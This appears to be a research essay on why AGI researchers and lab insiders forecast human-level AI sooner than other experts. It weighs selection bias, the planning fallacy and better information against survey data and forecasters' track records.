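Some employees have discussed the conflict of interest themselves. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said in one of the Palisade interviews that people should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her, SMARTmania reports. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), however, quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, as saying that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that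 this is "not a marketing stunt". He also says that executives soften their language in the press and are more frightened in private.

Coxon was talking about danger, but anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030 must also think very powerful AI could exist by then. If he is right, the dates some leaders give in public are no earlier than the ones they privately believe, and may be later. He is more credible because he no longer has a lab salary to protect. But he is one person describing private conversations, and someone who resigns in protest is likely to remember the most alarming ones.

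Prestige could bias predictions even when little money is involved. A researcher who thinks AGI is a century away will struggle to explain why anyone should work on it now, so AGI researchers may welcome early predictions more than late ones. Small research groups also compete for grants and donations.

Commercial incentives probably did not cause the original gap. Most of the AGI researchers in the 2015 comparison made their predictions before investors put large sums into AGI. If a salary from the AI industry made people expect human-level AI sooner, ESPAI's industry respondents should also have given earlier dates than its academic ones. Grace and colleagues tested whether respondents' answers varied with their backgrounds, and they describe differences by gender and place of study, but not by employer type.

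Frontier labs may differ from the rest of industry. The academics interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* were more sceptical about explosive progress than the researchers at frontier labs. Financial interest could explain this, but lab researchers may also have better information, or people who expect explosive progress may be more likely to join the labs. We can't tell from the interviews which of these explains the difference.

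### Hoping to live to see it

People may also predict human-level AI early because they want to see it. According to the Maes–Garreau law, people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lives. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would then predict human-level AI in about 50 years, while a 60-year-old with the same life expectancy would predict it in about 20.

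A good test of the law is whether older people predict shorter waits. If everyone followed the law exactly and expected to live to the same age, the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. Showing that most people predict AI within their lifetimes is weaker evidence, because a 40-year-old who says "in 25 years" probably expects to be alive then but may have chosen that date for other reasons.

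According to the Maes-Garreau law, people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive near the end of their own lifetimes. In the MIRI dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and how long they expect to wait for human-level AI, so age explains about 0.03% of the variation. In a separate summary, AI Impacts concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI.

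This result rules out a strong effect but not a weak one. Even if the calculation used all 65 predictions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.23. A few very late predictions could also hide a real pattern. Suppose the forecasters' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and people follow the law on average, with some random variation. If the predicted waits have a standard deviation of 30 years, the correlation should be −15/30 = −0.5, which is well outside that interval. If a few extreme answers raise the standard deviation of the waits to 60 years, the correlation should be only −0.25, which is just inside it. The dataset does contain such answers, since its mean date is 30 years later than its median.

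Wishful thinking could affect people of all ages equally, in which case this test would miss it. But it is unlikely to be the main reason for early predictions, because people who expect human-level AI sooner do not always expect it to go well. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI participants thought an existential catastrophe was three times as likely as the most-cited AI authors did. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner, and their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 10%, compared with 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America.

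### Why outsiders might predict too late

AI researchers outside AGI have a professional reason to be cautious, because the field's early predictions turned out badly. AI Impacts found that all six predictions made before 1980 gave a shorter wait for human-level AI than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Researchers who know this history may avoid early dates for fear of looking foolish.

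If researchers gave later dates in public than they believed, their survey answers should be earlier than their public statements. But AI researchers outside AGI gave a date 11 years later in Kruel's interviews than in public statements. This comparison can't show how common professional caution is, because cautious researchers may say nothing in public, so that most public statements would come from bolder ones. Surveys like ESPAI should reduce this caution, because answers are anonymous and respondents receive the same reward whatever date they give.

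Inattention is another possible cause, and LEAP, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides some evidence of it among the public. The public expected the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time to double from 1.5 to 3 hours between April and the end of 2026, but their median forecast for when it would reach eight hours was 2037. If the length kept doubling at the rate they expected for 2026, it would reach eight hours around the end of 2027. If it instead grew by the same number of hours each month, it would still get there in 2029.

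The experts and superforecasters were more consistent:

| Group | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Eight hours if the doubling continues | Group's answer for eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2030 |
| US public | 3 hours | About the end of 2027 | 2037 |

Some members of the public may have expected progress to slow sharply. It seems more likely that many answered the two questions without working out what one answer implied for the other. This would make their long-range forecast too late even though their short-range forecast was close to the experts'.

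Published AI researchers know far more about AI than the public does, but most of them have not closely studied when HLMI will arrive either. More than nine in ten of ESPAI's respondents had not thought a great deal about that, which may be why the form of the question affected their answers so much. A careless guess can be too early or too late, but people who had not thought much about AI would predict late if they assumed that the future would look much like the present.

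## Does the pattern across percentiles show whether the gap is bias or knowledge?

The gap grows from about 5 years among the soonest predictions to 18 at the median and at least 60 among the latest. Bias and knowledge should change a group's predictions in different ways, so this pattern might show which one causes the gap. Grace proposed this test in 2015 and concluded that it does little to settle the question. A worked example supports her conclusion, because three different explanations all produce a gap that widens similarly.

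### The shapes Grace expected

The planning fallacy should shrink every waiting time by the same fraction. In Grace's example, it halves them, so someone who would otherwise have said 20 years says 10, and someone who would have said 100 says 50.

Selection should make the AGI researchers' curve look like the early part of the AI researchers' curve, because people who expect human-level AI to come late rarely go into AGI research. If selection is weaker, the AGI researchers' curve should cover the same dates but with much more weight on the early ones.

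Grace suggests two possible signs of expertise. AGI researchers might avoid dates that they know to be wrong but outsiders name, or their predictions might form a narrower and more accurate band.

She thought all of these would produce similar graphs that roughly fit the data. AI Impacts still gives, as one of its reasons for believing in selection bias, that the real distributions match the ones selection would produce. That match is weak evidence if the other explanations fit about as well.

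### An invented example

In *A Quantile Shift Approach To Main Effects And Interactions*, Wilcox and Rousselet (2023) call a percentile-by-percentile comparison of two groups a shift function. Grace gave no figures for how well each explanation fits, but such figures are easy to calculate for made-up groups.

Suppose that everyone makes their prediction in 2008 and that the waits AI researchers predict follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the waits follow a normal curve. Waits then can't be negative, and a few are very long. If the median is 43 years, which gives 2051, and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.8, about two thirds of AI researchers expect to wait between 19 and 96 years. The 10th percentile is 15 years and the 90th is 120.

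There are three versions of the AGI group:

- **Selection:** AGI researchers are a small random sample of the people in the sooner half of this population.
- **Planning fallacy:** AGI researchers start with the same waits as everyone else and multiply them by 0.58.
- **Expertise:** AGI researchers' waits follow a narrower lognormal distribution, with a median of 25 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5.

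The 10th percentile of the sooner half is the 5th percentile of the whole population, or 43 × e^(0.8 × −1.645) = 11.5 years. The AI researchers' 10th percentile is 15.4 years, so the gap at this percentile is about 4 years.

| Explanation | Gap at the 10th percentile | Gap at the median | Gap at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 4 years | 18 years | 81 years |
| Planning fallacy | 6 years | 18 years | 50 years |
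| Expertise | 2 years | 18 years | 72 years |
| Real predictions | About 5 years | 18 years | At least 60 years |

The medians match because the numbers were chosen to make them match, so only the outer columns test the explanations. At the early end, where the real gap is 5 years, selection and the planning fallacy both come within two years of it, and expertise within three. At the late end, where the real gap is 60 years, selection and expertise give a larger gap and the planning fallacy gives a smaller one. None of these misses means much, since the real figures describe the rough ends of the two groups rather than their exact 10th and 90th percentiles.

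### Why the gap widens every time

If the planning fallacy explains the gap, AGI researchers cut 42% from each wait, which removes about 50 years from a 120-year wait but only about 6 from a 15-year one. If selection explains it, the earliest predictions in both groups are similar, but the AGI researchers' predictions stop at 43 years while the AI researchers' continue well past 100. If expertise explains it, the AGI researchers' dates are both earlier in general and closer together. These two effects partly cancel among the earliest predictions, because a narrower range includes fewer very early dates, but both make the latest AGI predictions earlier.

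All three have a simpler cause. A tenth of the AI researchers expect to wait less than about 15 years, and predictions can't be in the past, so the gap at the 10th percentile can't be larger than about 15 years. At the 90th percentile, it can be as large as 120 years. Almost any cause that makes AGI researchers' dates much earlier will therefore produce a wider gap among the latest predictions.

The pattern rules out the idea that AGI researchers subtract a fixed number of years. If they always subtracted 18, the gap would be 18 years at every percentile, and the earliest tenth of their dates would fall before 2008.

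### Where the three models differ

The models are easier to tell apart if one divides the share of AGI researchers who name a given date by the share of AI researchers who name it. Del Giudice (2023), in *Relative density clouds*, describes plots of this ratio and ways to split it into a part that comes from a shift in the average and a part that comes from a change in shape. In the invented example, the ratios are:

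| Wait | Selection | Planning fallacy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 years | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 40 years | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 80 years | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If selection explains the gap, the ratio stays at 2 up to the median and then drops to zero. If the planning fallacy explains it, the ratio falls steadily. If expertise explains it, the ratio rises to a peak at about 18 years and then falls, because well-informed people avoid both very early and very late dates.

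The largest differences are at waits of about 5 years, where there is almost no data. Fewer than one in 250 of the invented AI researchers expects to wait 5 years or less. Even in a group of 13 AGI researchers, the average number expecting to wait 10 years or less would be 0.9 under selection, 1.6 under the planning fallacy and 0.4 under expertise. Del Giudice warns that the ratio can move away from 1 by chance even when two groups come from the same distribution, especially where observations are few.

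The far tail and two other known features of the real predictions allow a further check:

| Feature | Selection | Planning fallacy | Expertise | Real predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers with an earlier date than the median AI researcher | 100% | 75% | 86% | About 85% |
| AGI researchers who expect to wait more than 75 years | 0% | 8% | 1% | 8% |
| Years in which the AGI curve is at least 20 points higher | 2030–2092 | 2026–2069 | 2030–2090 | Almost any date this century |

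Expertise fits the first row best, the planning fallacy fits the second best, and selection and expertise fit the third best. But the 8% in the second row, which comes from Armstrong's figures, is one person. In the first row, the planning fallacy predicts about 10 people out of 13, and the actual number is 11.

Strict selection doesn't fit the first two rows, because it allows no AGI researcher to have a later date than the median AI researcher, and two did. Milder selection isn't ruled out, since it would leave a few people with late dates in the field. The two late dates could also come from sorting errors or from how minPY records distant years.

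### Could 13 and 16 predictions be enough?

A sample this small gives very little information about the latest predictions. If we drew many random samples of 16 from the invented AI researchers, the second-latest answer would be between 86 and 167 years in about two thirds of them. That 81-year range is much larger than the 31-year difference between the smallest and largest gaps that the three models predict at the 90th percentile.

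Comparing whole curves is not much better. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, uses two statistics to compare forecast curves. One of them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest vertical distance between two curves. These are the distances between the three invented AGI curves:

| Models compared | Largest vertical distance |
|---|---|
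| Selection and planning fallacy | 25 percentage points |
| Selection and expertise | 14 percentage points |
| Planning fallacy and expertise | 11 percentage points |

With 13 AGI researchers, the distance has to be about 36 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even if the rival curve is known exactly. A distance of 11 points would be significant only with a sample of roughly 150.

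A test designed for one particular difference can do better. Expertise gives the AGI researchers a smaller log standard deviation than the AI researchers, while the planning fallacy leaves it unchanged. With 13 and 16 people, a one-sided test of the spread would detect this difference about half the time, and with about 30 people in each group it would do so 80% of the time. However, the test could not separate expertise from selection, because the sooner half has a log standard deviation of 0.48, almost the same as the 0.5 for expertise.

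These estimates are also generous. They assume that waits are exactly lognormal, that everyone predicts in the same year and that each date is the person's true median. The last two assumptions do not hold for the real predictions. A mixture of all three explanations is also possible and would be even harder to detect.

### Different causes can give identical curves

A survey of thousands of AGI researchers would fix the sample size problem, but in some cases two explanations would still predict exactly the same curve.

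Suppose AGI researchers have learned something that rules out any arrival after 2051, and their dates are otherwise distributed like those of AI researchers. Their curve is then the AI researchers' curve cut off at 2051, which is the same as the curve for the sooner half of AI researchers. The absence of later dates fits Grace's first sign of expertise, that there are dates informed people do not name, but strict selection also produces it. Outsiders should move their dates towards those of the AGI researchers if the cause is knowledge, but have no reason to if it is selection.

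Selection can also produce a pattern that looks like the planning fallacy. Statisticians use a weighted distribution to describe a sample in which some values are more likely to be included than others. According to *On Size Biased Kumaraswamy Distribution* (2016), Fisher introduced the idea to model bias in how observations are collected, and Rao later developed it into a general theory. Here, the weight is a person's chance of joining the AGI field.

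If this chance is proportional to the wait raised to some power k, the lognormal distribution keeps its shape, and every percentile is multiplied by the same number:

multiplier = e^(k × σ²)

where σ is the log standard deviation. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) contains a proof for k = 1, and Hegyi, in *Asymptotic multiplicity scaling*, a physics paper about particle collisions, gives the rule for higher powers. The same algebra works for negative powers, which favour short waits. With σ = 0.8 and k = −0.85, the multiplier is e^(−0.85 × 0.64) = 0.58.

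This is the number used for the planning fallacy in the example. Someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years would be about 1.8 times as likely to join the field as someone who expects it in 40 years, which is believable. The curve would match the planning fallacy's at every percentile, even though nobody had underestimated anything. The match is exact only for lognormal distributions, but only very good data would show a departure from one.

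More generally, selection can reproduce almost any AGI curve, as long as some AI researchers name each date in it. The chance of joining only has to follow the ratio in the earlier table. Under the expertise model, that ratio is highest at about 18 years, so selection would produce the same curve if people who expected human-level AI in about 18 years were the most likely to join, and the chance for others followed the ratio. The shape of the curves can therefore be evidence against a particular kind of selection, such as a strict cut-off, but not against selection in general.

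A narrow band is not a reliable sign of knowledge either. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. Someone with no information should say 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, so better information makes the forecasts vary more.

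Suppose several people estimate the chance that two coin tosses both land heads, when the first has landed heads and the second tails. People who have seen neither toss all say 25%. Someone who has seen only the first says 50%, and someone who has seen only the second says 0%. Similarly, if AGI researchers each know different things about their own projects, their predictions could be more spread out than those of outsiders.

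### Following the same people

Forecasts from before and after people join the field would be much more informative than a comparison of curves. The three explanations predict different changes, measured against AI researchers who stay outside AGI over the same years:

| Explanation | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already earlier than colleagues' dates | No further change |
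| Planning fallacy | Similar to colleagues' dates | All waits shrink by about the same fraction |
| Expertise | Similar to colleagues' dates | Dates change according to what people learn, and some may become later |

This would separate selection from the planning fallacy and expertise fairly well. Those two are harder to tell apart, since both could make most people's dates earlier after they join AGI research. People who leave could help, because the planning fallacy should weaken once they are no longer predicting their own work, while they would keep most of what they had learned.

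*Forecasting AI Progress* shows that researchers can be followed in this way, though it studied changes over time and not the effect of joining the AGI field. In 2019, the survey team recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 ESPAI. The team received 84 replies and could match 49 of them with earlier answers. The combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI among these 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076, but even this 14-year change was not statistically significant in such a small group.

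Dropout can also bias this kind of study. People who took their undergraduate degree in Asia tend to give earlier dates, and they made up 14% of those who replied in 2019 but 29% of those who did not.

A study of people who join the AGI field would need a very large initial sample. If one respondent in twenty joined between two rounds, finding 50 of them would take 1,000 people whose answers could be matched across both rounds. At the 2019 survey's matching rate of 14%, the first round would need about 7,000 respondents, more than twice as many as took part in the 2023 ESPAI. A survey team could need far fewer respondents if it recruited people who are about to start jobs at frontier labs.

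If someone predicts an earlier date after joining a lab, the change could reflect either bias or something they learned there. Satopää and colleagues call it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate bias from random error in forecasts of a single event, but they show how to do so with forecasts of many events whose outcomes are known. The arrival of human-level AI is a single event whose outcome is not yet known, so comparing the predicted dates alone cannot show whether AGI researchers are biased or better informed. The evidence has to come mainly from how well each group has predicted smaller advances in AI.

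## Have insiders been more accurate, and have others moved toward them?

AI specialists have predicted recent progress somewhat better than superforecasters have, and published AI researchers have moved their dates for human-level AI much closer to those of AGI researchers. Both facts suggest that people close to the work know something others don't. But one of the few dated predictions by a lab leader that can already be checked turned out to be too early, and forecasters who expected human-level AI soon were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

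### What insiders might know

People inside a lab could have three kinds of private information. They use models before anyone else, see the results of unpublished experiments, and learn from practice which methods keep improving with more computing power. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts written by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes company leaders as having the clearest view of the next generation of systems.

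LEAP's eighth wave suggests how far ahead early access can put insiders. In May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR's result of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview almost reached the 3.4 hours that experts expected by the end of the year. Staff who had worked with the model presumably knew before then that it was unusually capable. If the experts expected steady exponential growth from April's 1.5 hours, they would have expected 3.1 hours in early December, about seven months later than the staff.

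The labs also saw a result before others did in 2025. Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal.

Seeing models months before outsiders do doesn't seem enough to justify forecasts that differ by decades. Someone who sees next year's model today should make the forecast that a well-informed outsider will make next year, so early access can explain a gap only as large as the change in outsiders' forecasts over that time. In ESPAI, the date for HLMI moved earlier by 19 years between 2016 and the end of 2024, or a little over two years per year. At that rate, a six-month lead would explain a gap of about one year. Even at the fastest rate, between summer 2022 and October 2023, it would explain a gap of about five years.

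Competition probably keeps the lead short. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that the top US companies are zero to two months apart, so a company that holds a model back for long risks being overtaken.

One reply is that insiders' real advantage is in interpreting results that everyone can see. Suppose two forecasters, one of them an insider, agree that human-level AI will arrive when AI can complete tasks that take a person 2,048 hours, or about a year of work. The best public model can complete 2-hour tasks, so ten doublings remain, and the insider expects each to take six months.

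| What differs between the forecasters | Insider's wait | Outsider's wait | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insider has seen an unreleased model that manages 4 hours | 4.5 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| The outsider expects each doubling to take two years | 5 years | 20 years | 15 years |

Better judgement about trends could justify a gap of decades, because the expected pace of progress affects the forecast for all ten doublings, whereas seeing a secret model removes only one. Better judgement could also explain the gap in the older predictions, since AGI researchers in 2012 had no secret systems close to human level.

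However, outsiders can't easily tell whether insiders understand the trends well or trust their own methods too much. For example, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025 by a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives this about a 6% chance. The researcher still thinks such systems are more likely than not within ten years.

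Much of their disagreement is about how to extend public trends. The researcher extrapolated METR's measurements and predicted that AI would complete tasks of about 3 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. He or she argued that Anthropic's forecast required much faster progress, such as AI automating research engineering almost completely by December 2026. The Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours about seven months ahead of that extrapolation. This favours Anthropic's reading of the trend a little, but completing three-hour tasks is still very far from automating an engineer's job.

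### Specialists and superforecasters on the same questions

XPT provides the best direct comparison, because its participants answered the same questions in 2022 and the Forecasting Research Institute has since scored them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

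| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI wins IMO gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Dividing the experts' probability for an outcome by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that outcome favours the experts. The ratios range from about 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the IMO. The four outcomes aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. If that was essentially one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by closer to 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios, which would be correct if the outcomes were independent, would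 give odds of about 65 to 1.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, but on the IMO question both groups did worse than someone who knew nothing and answered 50%. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. Under this rule, the experts would score 0.84, the superforecasters 0.95, and the person who answered 50% would score 0.25.

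The IMO result was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. With slightly harder problems, the models might have missed gold, and the low forecasts would have looked sensible. Luck probably brought the gold forward by no more than a year, since several AI systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of predictions for that year.

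Over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The typical individual expert or superforecaster was no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend.

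The climate questions suggest another explanation for the experts' better results on AI. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI may be a field where that happened to be right. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and experts did so by more. Experts therefore expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

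XPT also compares AI specialists with generalists, not lab staff with other AI researchers. Only nine of the specialists gave a date for advanced AI, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute.

### More recent forecasts

LEAP's early results show the same underestimation. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The result is less dramatic than it looks, because there were only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader pointed out. Earlier models had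 solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one.

On another LEAP question, superforecasters came closest. They were the insiders here, since the question was about when AI would beat them at forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median dates by which each group expected AI to win: 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* said that AI had probably caught up already. Parity is not quite the same as winning, but all three dates now look late.

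A survey about 2025 allows a comparison between people with early and late dates for HLMI. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results:

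| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than the ones from XPT, though they were made only one year ahead instead of three. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, whereas the first group should have been more accurate if it understood AI better. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

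Even these optimistic forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Milestones in the surveys of published researchers

The 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the answers, and judges helped him decide whether AI had reached each milestone. The 2016 respondents looked well calibrated, because AI reached six milestones before their median date and six after it or not yet. They correctly predicted 2023 for the high-school essay.

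The 2022 respondents did far worse, despite having six more years of evidence. AI reached nine milestones earlier than they predicted and none later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They gave 2027 as the year when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although it had reached that level in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached another five milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

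Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. Respondents in both surveys seem to have picked a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard task. People who always say that a medium task is six years away will look very accurate if it happens six years later, but badly wrong if someone asks them again just before it happens. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later. This is about halfway between no change, which would mean respondents had kept the same dates, and six years, which would mean they had kept the same waits. The order in which researchers expected AI to achieve the tasks was also only weakly correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

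AI has since progressed in mathematics much faster than either group expected. The 2016 respondents thought AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, in 2051, and prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066. The 2022 respondents gave 2027 and 2037. By mid-2026, AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Whether any of these results would deserve a top journal is a matter of judgement, but 2066 already looks decades too late.

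Published researchers have therefore underestimated AI, at least since 2022. Unless insiders predicted more accurately over the same period, this doesn't support the idea that insiders know more.

### Predictions from people near the labs

The Forecasting Research Institute scored XPT participants on a common set of questions, but nobody has done this for lab leaders. 80,000 Hours judges that lab leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress but still too optimistic.

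Amodei, for example, predicted that AI would write 90% of code some time between June and September 2025. The Redwood Research post concludes that this did not come true, though it calls the situation complicated. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress. Anthropic employees said in autumn 2025 that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of the code they added to the company's software.

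The forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is still open. According to the same post, it will clearly have failed unless AI can almost fully automate AI research and most remote office work by July 2027. Anthropic did not state a probability. If it meant about 50%, one failure would be unsurprising and would not justify losing all confidence in the company's forecasts.

*AI 2027* contained far more detailed predictions, and its authors have graded the ones for 2025. For each measure, they divided the actual speed of progress by the speed in their scenario, so that 100% means exactly on schedule. The overall result was about 65%:

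- SWE-bench Verified was meant to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

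Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category to stop these from dominating. A simple average of the individual predictions gives a different score, 75%. The score for METR's coding measure also depends on the version of the forecast, because a graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace in a corrected version. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025, such as agents that impressed people but were unreliable, were accurate.

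*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. In a similar check, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would become less important.

Published researchers and XPT's superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, while Amodei and *AI 2027* expected somewhat faster progress. These errors are hard to compare because they concern different years and measures, but *AI 2027* was off by months over a period of less than a year, whereas published researchers' forecasts for some milestones were off by many years.

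### What happened to the earliest forecasts

AI's pioneers were insiders too, and many of them were badly wrong. The cleaned MIRI dataset contains six predictions from before 1980, and all of their predicted dates had passed by the end of 2009. The pioneers understood their programs better than anyone else did but overestimated how far the methods would go.

A larger poll from 1972 shows that many of their colleagues disagreed. The computer scientist Donald Michie reported the answers of British and American researchers working in or near machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says that 67 took part and that Michie's paper explains little about the method. Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, lists 63 answers about when AI would reach adult human level:

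| Predicted wait | Respondents | Corresponding year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 |

The median answer was 50 years. Respondents seem to have had only these five options, so some who chose 50 might have preferred 35. Even so, Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median was later than in almost all surveys since. The uncleaned MIRI collection has only eleven other predictions from before 1980, far fewer than the poll had respondents. The early field's reputation for wild optimism therefore comes largely from a few people who published their views.

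When Grace wrote, almost three quarters of the respondents could still have been right. By 2026, 37 of the 63 (59%) had been too early, unless one counts today's systems as human-level. The typical researcher in 1972 expected human-level AI later than the famous pioneers did, but still too early.

This history weakens the argument for trusting insiders, because it shows that understanding a system well is not enough to know when its successors will match people. It doesn't refute the argument, since today's labs have decades of measurements that the pioneers lacked.

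### Have other groups moved toward the insiders?

If AGI researchers know something that others don't, the others should gradually move towards them as the information spreads. Several groups have changed their forecasts:

| Group | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (ESPAI) | Date for HLMI | 2061 (2016) | 2042 (2024) |
| Superforecasters (LEAP) | Expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 7.50 (summer 2025) | 7.89 (spring 2026) |
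| Experts (LEAP) | The same | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| US public (LEAP) | The same | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| Metaculus users | Date for general AI | 2031 (early 2025) | 2033 (February 2026) |

ESPAI shows the clearest movement. The AGI researchers in the 2015 comparison had a median date of 2033. Published researchers gave a date 28 years after that in the 2016 survey but only 9 years after it in 2024, while today's lab leaders still give dates close to 2033 or slightly earlier. So mostly the outsiders moved, as one would expect if the AGI researchers had been better informed all along. The comparison is rough, because the definitions and the people differ and 2033 is only an upper bound on what the AGI researchers believed.

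If published researchers had kept predicting a wait of 45 years, as they did in 2016, their date at the end of 2024 would have been 2069, so a habit of predicting the same wait can't explain the change.

But outsiders could have moved without learning anything from insiders. Anyone could use ChatGPT and conclude that AI was progressing faster than expected. A surprise like this would bring cautious forecasters closer to optimistic ones even if the optimists had only been lucky.

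The LEAP figures compare answers from the same people, so a change in who took part can't explain the shifts. Superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20, which roughly halved the gap between them, from 0.36 to 0.17. The public raised its estimate by only 0.07, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. People who follow AI closely therefore seem to be converging, while the public is not.

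These averages obscure how little most participants changed their answers. According to Forecasting Research Institute figures, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The scale also measures how much AI will matter by 2040, not when it will reach human level, so someone could raise their estimate because they expect AI to spread faster through the economy, without changing their date for AGI.

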